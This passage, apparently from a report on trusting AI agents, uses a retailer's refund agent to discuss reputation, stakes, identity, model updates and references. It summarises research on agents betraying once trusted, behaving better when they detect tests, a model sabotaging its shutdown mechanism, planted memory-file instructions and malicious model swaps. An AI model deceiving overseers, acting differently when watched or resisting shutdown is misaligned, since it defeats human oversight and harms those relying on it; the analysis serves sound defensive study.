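so an agent with a level of 0.9 gets a volume of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9.

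In each period the agent either works honestly or betrays its customers. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of business, less the cost of doing the work well. Betrayal brings in a share θ of the business, less the cost of re-entering the market, and the agent then continues from a worse position. A better reputation raises both the value of future fees and the amount within reach today. When reputations change very slowly, the temptation to betray grows with reputation if

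θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of all the fees that one unit of business will ever bring in. If the agent can steal more than that from the unit today, each improvement in its reputation makes betrayal more attractive.

The values in Gatta and colleagues' simulations are close to this boundary. The fee is 6 per cent, the share an agent can steal is 70 per cent, and re-entry costs 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v over the agent's lifetime, while betrayal is worth 0.7v minus about 0.045 for starting again, so betrayal pays only if the agent's volume is above about 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v and honesty pays at every volume. The same reputation system can therefore reward honesty among patient agents and betrayal among slightly less patient ones.

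This simple rule holds only while reputations change slowly. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that the rule became less accurate as reputations changed faster. A better reputation then raised temptation in some positions and lowered it in others.

One remedy is to require the agent to post a stake, a deposit proportional to its business, which it forfeits if it misbehaves. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, a stake of 10 per cent is enough, reducing the proceeds of betrayal to 0.6v. Locking up the money costs 3 per cent per period, which leaves honest work worth 0.57v. Because an agent that betrays must also bear the cost of starting again, betrayal no longer pays at any volume.

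However, the stake also costs honest agents about 5 per cent of their lifetime earnings in this example, and it can make their work worse. Gatta and colleagues show that as the stake rises, an agent that always stays honest puts no more effort into quality, and may put in less, because additional business is worth less to it. They recommend setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires.

If the locked money could earn a lot elsewhere, raising the stake can even increase a busy agent's temptation to act dishonestly. In the slow-moving case, a higher stake never makes an honest agent dishonest as long as the fee exceeds the cost of the stake. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee, but honest agents would then have little reason to stay.

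In the model, betrayal generally benefited the agent in fewer situations when it had to start again with no reputation than when it kept its old identity with a damaged score. This gives the retailer a reason to discard the agent's record after a deliberate theft instead of averaging the theft in. With averaging, one theft after 1,000 clean refunds would leave the agent with a success rate of 99.9 per cent.

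*Tempting the Agent* is a theoretical paper and uses no market data. Its model assumes that misconduct always damages the agent's position, and leaves out fake ratings. An agent that could steal unnoticed, or buy a new reputation, would have more reason to betray than the model implies.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

The value of starting again depends on how the market treats strangers. With earnings of 10 per period, a discount factor of 0.95 and new identities that cost nothing, the condition gives these thresholds:

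| Treatment of a newcomer | Value of starting again | Betrayal pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust at once | 200 | 10 |
| Between five and six periods without pay | 150 | 57.5 |
| 20 periods without pay | 72 | 132 |
| No admission | 0 | 200 |

A long probation deters betrayal, but nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, so both have to go through it. With a 20-period probation, an honest newcomer loses 128 of the 200 that its business would otherwise be worth.

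*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in a large market where people can change names freely. In its model, players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the partner gets −1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players after each period.

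If names are permanent, nearly everyone can cooperate, because players can punish anyone who has just cheated. If names are free, a cheat escapes by coming back as a stranger. Cooperation then survives if newcomers pay dues: they cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. When mistakes are rare and the market is large, the average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period, compared with 1 under permanent names.

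In a large market, somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so a rule of distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated would leave them under suspicion nearly all the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues, the rule of distrusting all newcomers at first.

They also point out that making newcomers start with low stakes is less efficient than making them pay established players. If a firm runs the refund agent at half price during its probation, the retailer gains the money the firm loses. If the agent works under a $50 limit instead, nobody gains from the larger refunds it could have handled. But their model leaves out the retailer's main reason for the limit, which is that a player can do more damage when the stakes are higher.

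An entry fee could replace probation, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out an honest participant with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once for each market. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The participant stays anonymous but can't come back under a second trusted name.

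For AI agents, such an identifier would have to go to the responsible company or person, because one owner can start any number of agents. Someone who can register a new company cheaply could still get another identifier, so the intermediary would also have to check who owns the company.

### Whose incentives these are

In the models, the party wants income, but an agent's income goes to its owner. Gatta and colleagues allow for this by saying that the agent or whoever controls it may decide to betray.

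If a dishonest firm runs an obedient model, the economic argument applies in full. The firm compares its gain at stage 3 with the value of its reputation, and changes the agent's instructions if the gain is larger. Even if the agent handled every earlier refund properly, it did so under instructions that the firm can replace at any time.

The case is different if the firm is honest but the model pursues an aim of its own. The firm then loses the fees and the stake, but the model may not respond to such losses, as Shajari argues. The model could still have something to lose, such as the chance to keep running or to pursue its aim later. The condition would then have the same form, but the retailer wouldn't know any of its values and couldn't change them by setting a fee or a stake.

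Financial incentives still help indirectly. A firm with a $20,000 deposit at risk has a reason to test its model, monitor it and replace it if necessary. How much this protects the retailer depends on how well the firm can detect problems in the model.

A model also needs some way to carry a strategy from one stage to the next. A refund agent that starts each conversation afresh has no information about how long its clean record is unless its memory or instructions provide it. But even with no long-term plan, it could behave well when supervised and badly when unsupervised if training had left it with a habit of responding to signs of supervision.

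### Awareness of tests

An agent can behave differently in tests only if it can recognise them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. The model showed awareness of being tested in 2 per cent of cases at the start of the run and 20.6 per cent by the end. They also found evidence that this awareness leads models to take fewer covert actions.

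The figure comes from what the model wrote in its reasoning. It could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Part of the rise could also come from a model writing out more of its thoughts than before. Awareness alone isn't deceit, since an honest employee also knows when an inspector is visiting. The effect of awareness on behaviour is more worrying for anyone who promotes agents based on tests.

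In 2026, OpenAI's long-horizon model misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The model may behave better in tests, or the tests may have been too short or too simple to bring out the problem.

Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested than an artificial exercise does. The retailer should therefore give more weight to 1,000 real refunds at stage 2 than to 1,000 invented ones. But the agent can read the $50 limit in its instructions, so it may be able to tell that it is at an early stage.

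### How AI models treat a proven partner

Betrayal also becomes easier when an agent's checker becomes less vigilant, and that checker may itself be an AI model. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, published in June, Chen (2026) measured this with a survival game. Four agents each know one part of a password, and the team escapes if one of them submits all four parts correctly. Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth follows a script. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin, and an agent that submits a wrong password dies. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random.

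Chen compared models that remembered earlier games, in which the scripted partner had always been right, with the same models without that memory.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% |
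| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8%, not statistically significant |

The four more capable models cut their total checks per game by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. That total includes checks on other copies of the same model. Chen also reports the average share of checks that went to the scripted partner, which implies that Opus's checks on the partner fell from about 1.2 per game to 0.2. GPT-5.1 made only about 0.2 checks on the partner per game to begin with, so most of its reduction was in checks on copies of itself. Its results are therefore better evidence of trust in the whole team than of trust in one proven partner.

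Checking less was the right policy in this game. The model that never learned to trust had the lowest score in every scenario with failures, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. The models also went back to checking more after failures. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong in two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks in the games where the partner was right, compared with 1.3 when the partner never failed. Even 2.5 was only about half the number of checks it made without memory.

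The partner's failures followed a fixed schedule, and it gained nothing from them. The experiment therefore measures how checkers respond to a partner's record, with only five runs per model for the fully reliable partner. It doesn't include a partner that waits for the checks to stop before failing, and reducing checks on such a partner because of its good record would be a mistake. A retailer that uses one agent to check another could avoid this by setting a minimum number of checks in the software that the checker can't lower.

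### What can be done about it

The retailer can discourage betrayal most directly by keeping the gain from it small. If the stage 3 limit is $5,000 a day instead of $20,000, a firm that steals for one day gets less than the $5,750 at which betrayal becomes profitable. But if the theft could go unnoticed for three days, the limit would have to be about $1,900 a day.

Checks before payment also reduce the gain, but with the $20,000 limit they would have to stop at least 71 per cent of the stolen money to make betrayal unprofitable. Reviewers who caught 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would leave the firm with about $17,300. All these figures assume that the retailer eventually discovers the theft, because otherwise the firm keeps its reputation as well as the money.

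A cap limits the loss even if the retailer has misjudged the goals of the agent or its owner. But it also limits useful work, and it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can measure in dollars, such as the misuse of customers' data.

Developers can also look for evidence beyond the agent's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, studying its internal activity and examining how it was trained. Suppose a test based on such evidence flags half of the models that are only waiting for larger stakes, and 5 per cent of the honest ones. A pass would lower the manager's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. A clean record would leave it unchanged, because both kinds of model would produce one.

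Those detection rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. Researchers can train models to misbehave and see whether a test finds them, but a model that developed the same tendency by accident might look different inside. Gatta and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs and hardware checks as a complement to reputation. These can make it harder for a dishonest owner to swap the software, but they don't show what a model will do with more authority.

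Many of the failures people have seen happened in the open, which also counts against the worst fears. OpenAI's long-horizon model published its benchmark results where anyone could read them, which an agent waiting for a better opportunity would be unlikely to do. Failures like this suggest that ordinary faults are common in current agents, and a good record is useful evidence against those faults. But these failures reveal little about how many agents are holding back, because an agent that holds back successfully doesn't appear among them. The retailer can reasonably use the record to judge its agent's competence, but it should set the limit at each stage as if the record were no evidence of the agent's motives.

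## Which agent a record describes, and what an update does to it

The retailer files its 1,000 clean refunds under the name "refund agent". That name can stay the same while almost everything behind it changes, from the model to the supplier's owners. To rely on the record, a manager has to know what produced it and how much of that has changed since.

### What the name covers

| The record could describe | What can change under the same name | What the record helps with |
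|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer puts a new model behind an old product name | Prediction |
| The instructions | An employee edits the refund policy | Prediction, and blame for a bad rule |
| The tools | The payment firm changes what its refund command does | Prediction, and blame for a faulty tool |
| The memory | The agent stores something a customer told it | Prediction |
| The running copy | One copy stops and another takes over its queue | Blame, through the log |
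| The account or key | Anything that logs in with it | Blame, by tracing an action to the key's holder |
| The owner | Managers, staff, policies | Payment of damages |

To predict next month's error rate, the manager needs to consider the agent's weights, instructions, tools and memory together, because a fault in any of them can cause a refund error. A version, in the sense used so far, fixes the weights, instructions and tools but not the memory, so two copies of one version can behave differently once they have served different customers. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) mentions a demonstration from March in which Cisco researchers planted instructions in Claude Code's memory file. The instructions changed the agent's behaviour in later sessions and in other projects, because the agent treated the file as authoritative.

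If the agent paid a forged claim at 14:02 on Tuesday, then to assign blame the retailer needs the log of the copy that paid it, the version that copy was running, and the name of whoever last changed that version. It matters little that the copy stopped at 14:10, as long as the log survives. The fault may lie with the employee who wrote a careless rule, the supplier of a receipt reader, or the developer, and the retailer can't tell which from a log that contains only an account name.

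Compensation for the loss has to come from a person or company whose money a court can reach, regardless of how many copies of the agent were running or which company's model they used.

A record can therefore be useful for judging a company but much less useful for judging the model it runs. A supplier that has settled every claim for ten years is a safe company to contract with, but its history is weak evidence of how the model it installed this morning will behave.

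Records tied to an account are the easiest to keep and probably the easiest to abuse. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who registers an agent with a valid identifier, builds a good reputation, and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. The identifier still passes every check. The paper proposes verifying four things separately: a fingerprint of the model, its measured behaviour over time, its cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. It notes that SPIFFE, which certifies running processes, covers only the key, because it shows which program is running but not which weights.

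Their first two checks also have gaps. An honest update changes the fingerprint too, so a mismatch shows only that somebody has changed the model. A behaviour check catches a swap only if the new model acts differently on the tested cases, and a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are higher may not.

### How many agents there are

Even a complete log doesn't settle what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. A home-automation agent and an outside mapping service join in. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist,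 and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, divide the problem into two tasks, which they call thin and thick identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

They argue that the second task matters because owners can't watch everything. When a shop employee kills someone, the law can punish the employee as well as the employer, since the employee knew the plan and could most easily have dropped it. They expect the same to hold for agents that work for long periods towards goals their owners only partly know.

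A penalty deters only if it falls on the party that acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

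One test for a single agent adapts an idea from John Locke. Beliefs and desires belong to one agent if they work together to produce its actions. The test requires only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of fairly stable goals, not consciousness. By this test, a hundred copies that all work to settle claims under one policy might count as one refund agent. If half work to please customers and half to keep payouts down, they might count as two, even with identical weights.

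Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why the test is hard to apply:

- **Swarms.** When an agent launches many copies for one job, it is difficult to find where one bundle of beliefs and desires ends and the next begins.
- **Mixed models.** Systems from different companies work together, so the line between two products may not be the line between two sets of goals.
- **Gradual replacement.** An owner can change the weights, then the instructions, then the memory, and no single step clearly ends the old agent.
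- **Short lives.** Some instances last for one task and others for years, which makes a general rule hard to write.
- **Copying.** A copy may take only the weights, or also the instructions and the conversation so far, and two copies may each inherit a different part.
- **Hidden goals.** Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies can behave alike for different ends.

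Arbel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether models would resist a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more when the prompt described the machine as holding their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but the first change in wording reduced resistance only in o3. The second prompt also told the model that it would never run again, and a more dramatic prompt might increase resistance for other reasons.

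### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues don't try to solve the counting problem directly. They propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that people would own and AI systems would run. If one supplied the refund agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A public registry gives it a number and lists its public keys.
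2. An AI manager receives the A-corp's private key, which lets it spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents. One agent might approve purchases of up to $100 and another only read settings.
4. The retailer checks an agent's token against the registry before dealing with it. The registry can also list limits on the amount, the type of transaction and the end date.
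5. The law treats whatever an agent does with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't escape by arguing that a subordinate agent went beyond its job.

A victim could sue the A-corp, whose owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could hold the owners liable for more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, committed fraud, mixed the A-corp's money with their own or underfunded it.

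An A-corp would sort agents by their goals because it holds money and computing power, which an agent needs for almost any goal. A manager that pursues a goal therefore has reason to give broad authority only to agents that share it, and narrow tokens to the rest. If it misjudges another agent, that agent may spend the money on something else, and the A-corp eventually runs out of computing power and stops. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and nobody outside would have to count the systems inside them.

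An A-corp would give the retailer a stable party to pay and to sue, and the signed tokens would help assign blame because investigators could trace each one to its issuer. The A-corp would be much less useful for predicting how its agents will behave. Like any company, it could carry on after every model inside it had changed, so a long clean history under its name may describe models that nobody runs any more.

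### Objections, and a simpler rule

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and loss, which nobody has shown that AI systems do. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument needs only behaviour that tends towards goals. That answers the philosophical objection but leaves open the practical question of whether a given model will act differently when an A-corp's money is at risk. They have built an online simulation that lets readers watch language models respond to changed legal incentives. But a model that reacts to a fine described in a prompt may still ignore one during months of real work, and nobody has tried out an A-corp.

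Another worry is the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates only until it can betray people successfully. An A-corp would give such an AI resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can confiscate resources held in the open, that a lawful way to acquire resources makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they trade under. These are reasons to expect fewer betrayals, but confiscation happens after the harm and recovers only what is left.

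A third objection is that A-corps could control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation will go to someone anyway, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps, limit their size or keep them out of critical sectors.

Another problem is that an A-corp may hold too little money to cover the losses its agent causes. Suppose the A-corp behind the refund agent holds $5,000, and the agent pays out $20,000 in bad refunds in one day at stage 3. Unless a court makes the owners pay, the retailer recovers at most $5,000. The owners can also take out the money that is supposed to discipline the AI manager. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner who dislikes how the manager spends it might withdraw it as dividends and close the company, although the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the manager spend some on its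 own goals.

Some legal scholars reject the whole approach. Arbel and colleagues cite Lynn LoPucki, who has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. They also discuss Jack Balkin, who thinks the key question is how the law should divide rights and duties among humans when AI systems cause benefits or injuries.

Balkin's view suggests a simpler rule: every agent must have a responsible person or firm behind it, and the law deals with that party. The retailer could accept an outside agent only if its key can be traced to a company that has agreed in writing to pay for whatever an agent does with that key. It then wouldn't matter whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen, and shops wouldn't each have to learn who owns every agent. Arbel and colleagues compare their registry to credit cards, where the shop checks that the card is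 valid and the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless a legal process requires disclosure. The same arrangement would work under the simpler rule.

The simpler rule fails if the firm is bankrupt, out of reach, or unable to have prevented the harm. A deposit or insurance can deal with the first two cases, so the main disagreement is over the third. Arbel and colleagues think that agents will increasingly act in ways no owner could reasonably control, so the law will have to put pressure on the agents themselves. But an owner who can't control an agent's choices can still control its permissions, including its spending limit, how long its tokens last, and whether it runs. For refunds, those controls seem more dependable than a penalty that may not change the model's behavior. A public registry of keys and owners would help under either approach, and a government could set one up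 without letting AI systems run companies.

### A new model under an old name

Even if the retailer knows who will pay for the agent's mistakes, it doesn't know whether the agent will make more of them after an update. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test scores move between releases of open models. It compared three generations from each of four product lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), which gave eight steps from one generation to the next. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, under three prompts. One benchmark covers truthfulness, two cover social bias, and two cover safety (recognising toxic language and judging which requests to refuse).

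Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points per step, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where the models stayed the same and only chance varied. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse, so a newer model was not reliably better.

| Line | Truthfulness, first generation | Second | Third | Average change per step, all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 41.8% | 39.8% | 50.8% | 8.6 points |
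| Qwen | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% | 11.3 points |
| Mistral | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 3.7 points |
| Gemma | 44.8% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 8.3 points |

The last column is the average change in the scores that Fan and colleagues published. A company that had followed only Mistral might have thought it safe to carry scores forward from one generation to the next. If it had then done so with Qwen's second generation, it would have relied on a truthfulness score twice as high as the third generation's.

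The audit covered only small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, run in compressed form. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. Fan and colleagues didn't check whether another 200 questions would have given the same result. Three of the eight steps also changed the size of the model, and one of those compared two sizes released at about the same time, so it hardly counts as an update. The simulation treated answers as independent although every model was given the same questions, so the researchers present their ratio of 3.6 as an effect size, not as a significance test.

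No benchmark in the audit had a model take actions, and a new generation is a bigger change than a routine patch, so the 8 points can't be converted into a change in refund errors. Fan and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion that their data do support, which is that a score applies only to the exact release tested and anyone relying on it should measure again after each material change. They recommend publishing each score with the release's identifier and the test date.

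A retailer can do this only if it knows the model has changed. If the developer offers fixed versions, choosing one lets the retailer decide when to update and keep the old version running while it tests the new one.

### Edits to an agent's own files

Most changes to an agent are smaller than a switch to a new model. Agents such as Claude Code read skill files, which explain how to carry out particular tasks, and people or the agents themselves may edit these files every week. Leshin, Shah and Timmis, at the company Project VAIL, devised a way to estimate how each edit shifts one trait of the agent, its tendency to seek sensitive data.

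They use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If E(B) and E(A) are the lists for a file before and after an edit, both scaled to length 1, the direction of the edit is

d = (E(A) − E(B)) / |E(A) − E(B)|

and its score is

score = d · w + b

The weights w and the constant b come from a regression on edits already labeled from −1 (much more careful with data) to +1 (much keener to collect it). A positive score means the edit probably makes the agent seek more data.

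To test the method, Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files and wrote artificial edits that clearly raised or lowered the trait. Five files got both kinds of edit, which made 68 pairs. They predicted the direction of the change in each pair from the other 67 and were right for 62, or 91.2 per cent. The six errors all had scores close to zero. Keyword rules were right for 63.2 per cent, while GPT-5.4, which read the edits, got all 68 right. Leshin and colleagues defend their method because it is fast, can be inspected and always gives the same score, but they suggest that a language model may be the better judge when an irreversible decision depends on the answer.

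Every edit in the test set was meant to change the trait, whereas nearly all real edits have nothing to do with it. Suppose 5 of 1,000 edits make an agent seek more data, and the method wrongly flags 8.8 per cent of the others. It would raise about 88 false alarms to find four or five real cases. The true rate of false alarms is unknown. It could be higher, because the method scales every difference to the same length, so a corrected typo counts for as much as a rewrite. Requiring a high score before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss some subtle edits.

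Leshin and colleagues also ran the method on an agent they use as an engineering assistant. The highest-scoring edit added many functions for logging in to machines and setting up new ones, which is a sensible thing to flag. They suggest adding up the scores of a skill's successive edits, which could reveal a slow drift that no single edit would show.

If an edit told the refund agent to ask for card numbers, a high score would be a good reason to read that edit. The score wouldn't show whether the agent now pays more refunds that it shouldn't, because the method examines the text of the instructions, not what the agent does with them.

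The scheme can also work between companies. A trusted server scores one company's edits for another, so the companies don't have to exchange the files or the scoring. It suits companies that already have a relationship, because a dishonest company could submit the wrong files.

### Testing again what the change could affect

Repeating every test after every edit would be safe but slow, and staff would soon look for ways round it. A more practical method is to list the claims that support the permission, work out which of them depend on the changed part, and test only those again. For the $50 permission, the list could look like this:

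| Claim | After a shorter return period | After a new receipt reader | After a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system blocks refunds over $50 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The agent finds the right order and amount | Keep | Keep | Test |
| The agent applies the return policy | Test | Keep | Test |
| The agent rejects forged receipts | Test | Test | Test |
| Reviewers catch most bad refunds | Keep | Keep | Test |

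Some of the links are easy to miss. A shorter return period gives customers who just missed the deadline a reason to alter the date on a receipt, so the forgery test needs new cases even though the receipt reader hasn't changed. A new model may make mistakes that look different from the old model's, and reviewers who learned to spot the old kind may overlook them.

The second example is what Reynolds calls a failure to compose, in which two findings can each be sound but not support a conclusion together. One test may show that the new model rarely errs, and an earlier test that reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors. Multiplying the new model's error rate by the 10 per cent that reviewers miss would suggest that very few mistakes go undetected, but the reviewers were tested on a different model's errors. After an update, the retailer should therefore treat many of its claims as unresolved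 again, in Reynolds's sense.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, takes the same position for machines that can hurt people. It limits every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment and structure of authority, and warns against assuming that evidence still holds after a material change. It adds that parts which work well separately can fail together, because each relies on assumptions that the others break.

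The main weakness of selective testing is that people draw up the list of dependencies and can get it wrong. A language model reads all its instructions together, so a new sentence about return dates could change how it treats warranty claims. To guard against this, the retailer could test a small random sample of every kind of refund after any change. If 59 cases showed no errors, it could rule out an error rate above 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That wouldn't justify promoting the agent, but the test would probably reveal an edit that had broken something badly.

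### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same difficulty with medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that is retrained every few months, this could mean almost constant review. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

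The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance asks for three parts:

- A **description of modifications** lists the specific changes, and states whether they will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same ones.
- A **modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update.
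- An **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a program alerts nurses in intensive care when a patient is getting worse. Its plan might let the company retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches as large a share of real emergencies in a fixed set of tests. If a retrained version fails those tests, the old one stays in use. If the company wants the program to recommend drug doses, the company needs a new review, because the plan covers only changes that keep the program within its intended use.

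The retailer could write a similar plan for its agent. The plan might let employees add products or change the return period on their own, as long as the new instructions pass the policy and forgery tests without an error in 299 cases. Otherwise, the old instructions stay. Raising the limit to $5,000 is a promotion, so a manager would have to decide on it outside the plan.

The comparison has limits. A medical manufacturer usually controls how it retrains its software, so it can describe the next version in some detail. A retailer that rents a model from a developer could name the tests the next model has to pass, but not what will be different about it. The FDA is an outside reviewer, while at the retailer the manager who wants the update may also write the plan. In both cases someone approves the plan before there are any results, so the tests have to be good enough to catch a bad update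 without further review.

### Old refunds at a discount

Suppose the old version of the retailer's agent paid 3,000 refunds without a mistake, and the new version has paid 200 since the update. Ignoring the 3,000 seems wasteful, because much of the agent may be the same, but counting them in full assumes that the update changed nothing that matters.

The power prior, a method that the biostatisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described in 2000, allows anything in between. It raises the probability of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data:

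posterior(p) ∝ (new data given p) × (old data given p)ᵃ × prior(p)

Here p is the error rate of the new version. With no mistakes in either record, and a uniform prior that treats all error rates as equally likely at the start, this becomes

posterior(p) ∝ (1 − p)²⁰⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ᵃ

so each old refund counts as the fraction a of a new one. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(3000a + 201))

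where the uniform prior accounts for the one extra case.

| Credit for each old refund | Clean refunds in effect | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3,200 | 0.09% |
| One half | 1,700 | 0.18% |
| One tenth | 500 | 0.6% |
| None | 200 | 1.5% |

The limit at the bottom is about sixteen times the limit at the top, and the only difference is the manager's choice of a. The formula can't determine a, because a expresses how relevant the old version is to the new one, and a count of clean refunds contains no information about what changed between them. Statisticians can base the fraction partly on how well the two records agree, but that helps little here, because a new version with an error rate of 1 per cent, far worse than the old record allows, would still get through 200 refunds without a mistake 13 per cent of the time.

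The fraction of old evidence that still counts after an update has to be based on knowledge of that update. A retailer that has compared its agent's error rates before and after ten earlier edits has some basis for choosing the fraction. It may need different fractions for different updates and tasks. Old evidence about finding the right order might count almost fully after a change to the agent's tone of voice, but after a switch to a new model, old evidence about handling forged receipts might count for almost nothing.

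The manager should set the fraction before she looks at the results. Otherwise, she could count a good old record in full and dismiss a bad one as the work of a version that no longer exists.

She can also work backwards from the upper limit she needs. To keep it at 0.3 per cent, each old refund has to count for about 27 per cent of a new one. She still has to judge whether the two versions are at least that similar, but that is easier to argue about than an arbitrary number.

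She may not need the old record for small refunds. Without it, the new version needs another 797 clean refunds to reach 0.3 per cent, which takes two nights at 400 a night if somebody checks them properly. Refunds above $50 are so much rarer that 797 of them would take about 100 nights, and the developer may well have released another model by then.

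## References and reputation scores passed between operators

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent offers it to a furniture shop. The shop has no record of its own on the agent, so its manager asks the first retailer how it did. The retailer replies that it has had the agent for a year and is very happy with it. Even if that is true, the manager can't estimate an error rate from it, and she doesn't know whether the supplier would give her the same version.

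### What a reference has to state

A useful reference would let her repeat the retailer's own reasoning. With invented details, it could look like this:

| Item | The retailer's entry | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, instructions and tools as of September 1 | An update may have changed the agent since |
| Tasks | Refunds up to $50 on clothing | Furniture refunds are larger and harder to judge |
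| Number of cases | 1,000 refunds in 30 days | It limits how low an error rate the record can show |
| Supervision | An employee checked every refund and caught 45 of 50 planted errors | Careless checking makes a record look clean |
| Failures | No wrong payments found, two customers wrongly refused | The two kinds of mistake cost different amounts |
| Issuer's interest | The supplier pays for referrals with a discount | The retailer gains if the shop signs up |
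| Expiry | December 1, or the next change of model | Old evidence may no longer apply |

She can calculate from these entries, as the retailer did, that the agent wrongly pays at most about 0.37 per cent of small refunds, with 90 per cent confidence. Without the result for the planted errors, she wouldn't know how many mistakes the employee might have missed.

Even a complete reference covers only the agent's refunds on cheap clothes, while a refund on a sofa may depend on who scratched it, so the reference can shorten the shop's own supervised trial but can't replace it. How much shorter the trial can be depends on how much the shop trusts the reference. If the reference raises the shop's confidence that the agent meets the retailer's goal from 10 to 50 per cent, the conservative Bayesian method cuts the number of error-free refunds the shop needs from 1,902 to 1,089.

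### Why references are incomplete

The retailer has reasons to write less than it knows. If it praises the agent and the shop then loses money, the shop may blame the retailer. If it criticises the agent, the supplier may threaten to sue. Its safest reply is to confirm only that it used the agent and for how long. Many employers answer questions about former staff in the same way.

Some of the most useful details are confidential. A description of the forged receipts that got through would help the shop but also future forgers. The retailer may not want a competitor to know how much it loses to fraud, and its contract with the supplier may forbid publishing test results.

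Commercial ties can bias a reference in either direction. A retailer has a reason to be generous if it earns a discount for referrals, but little reason to help the shop choose well if the two compete.

Satisfied operators are also easier to find than dissatisfied ones, because the supplier chooses whom to recommend and unhappy customers have often left. Suppose 20 firms have tried the agent and 12 were satisfied. If the supplier picks three referees, all three will be satisfied, so the shop will learn almost nothing from their answers. If the shop picks three of the 20 at random, all three will be satisfied only 19 per cent of the time. The manager would do better to ask for a full list of customers, including former ones, and choose from it herself.

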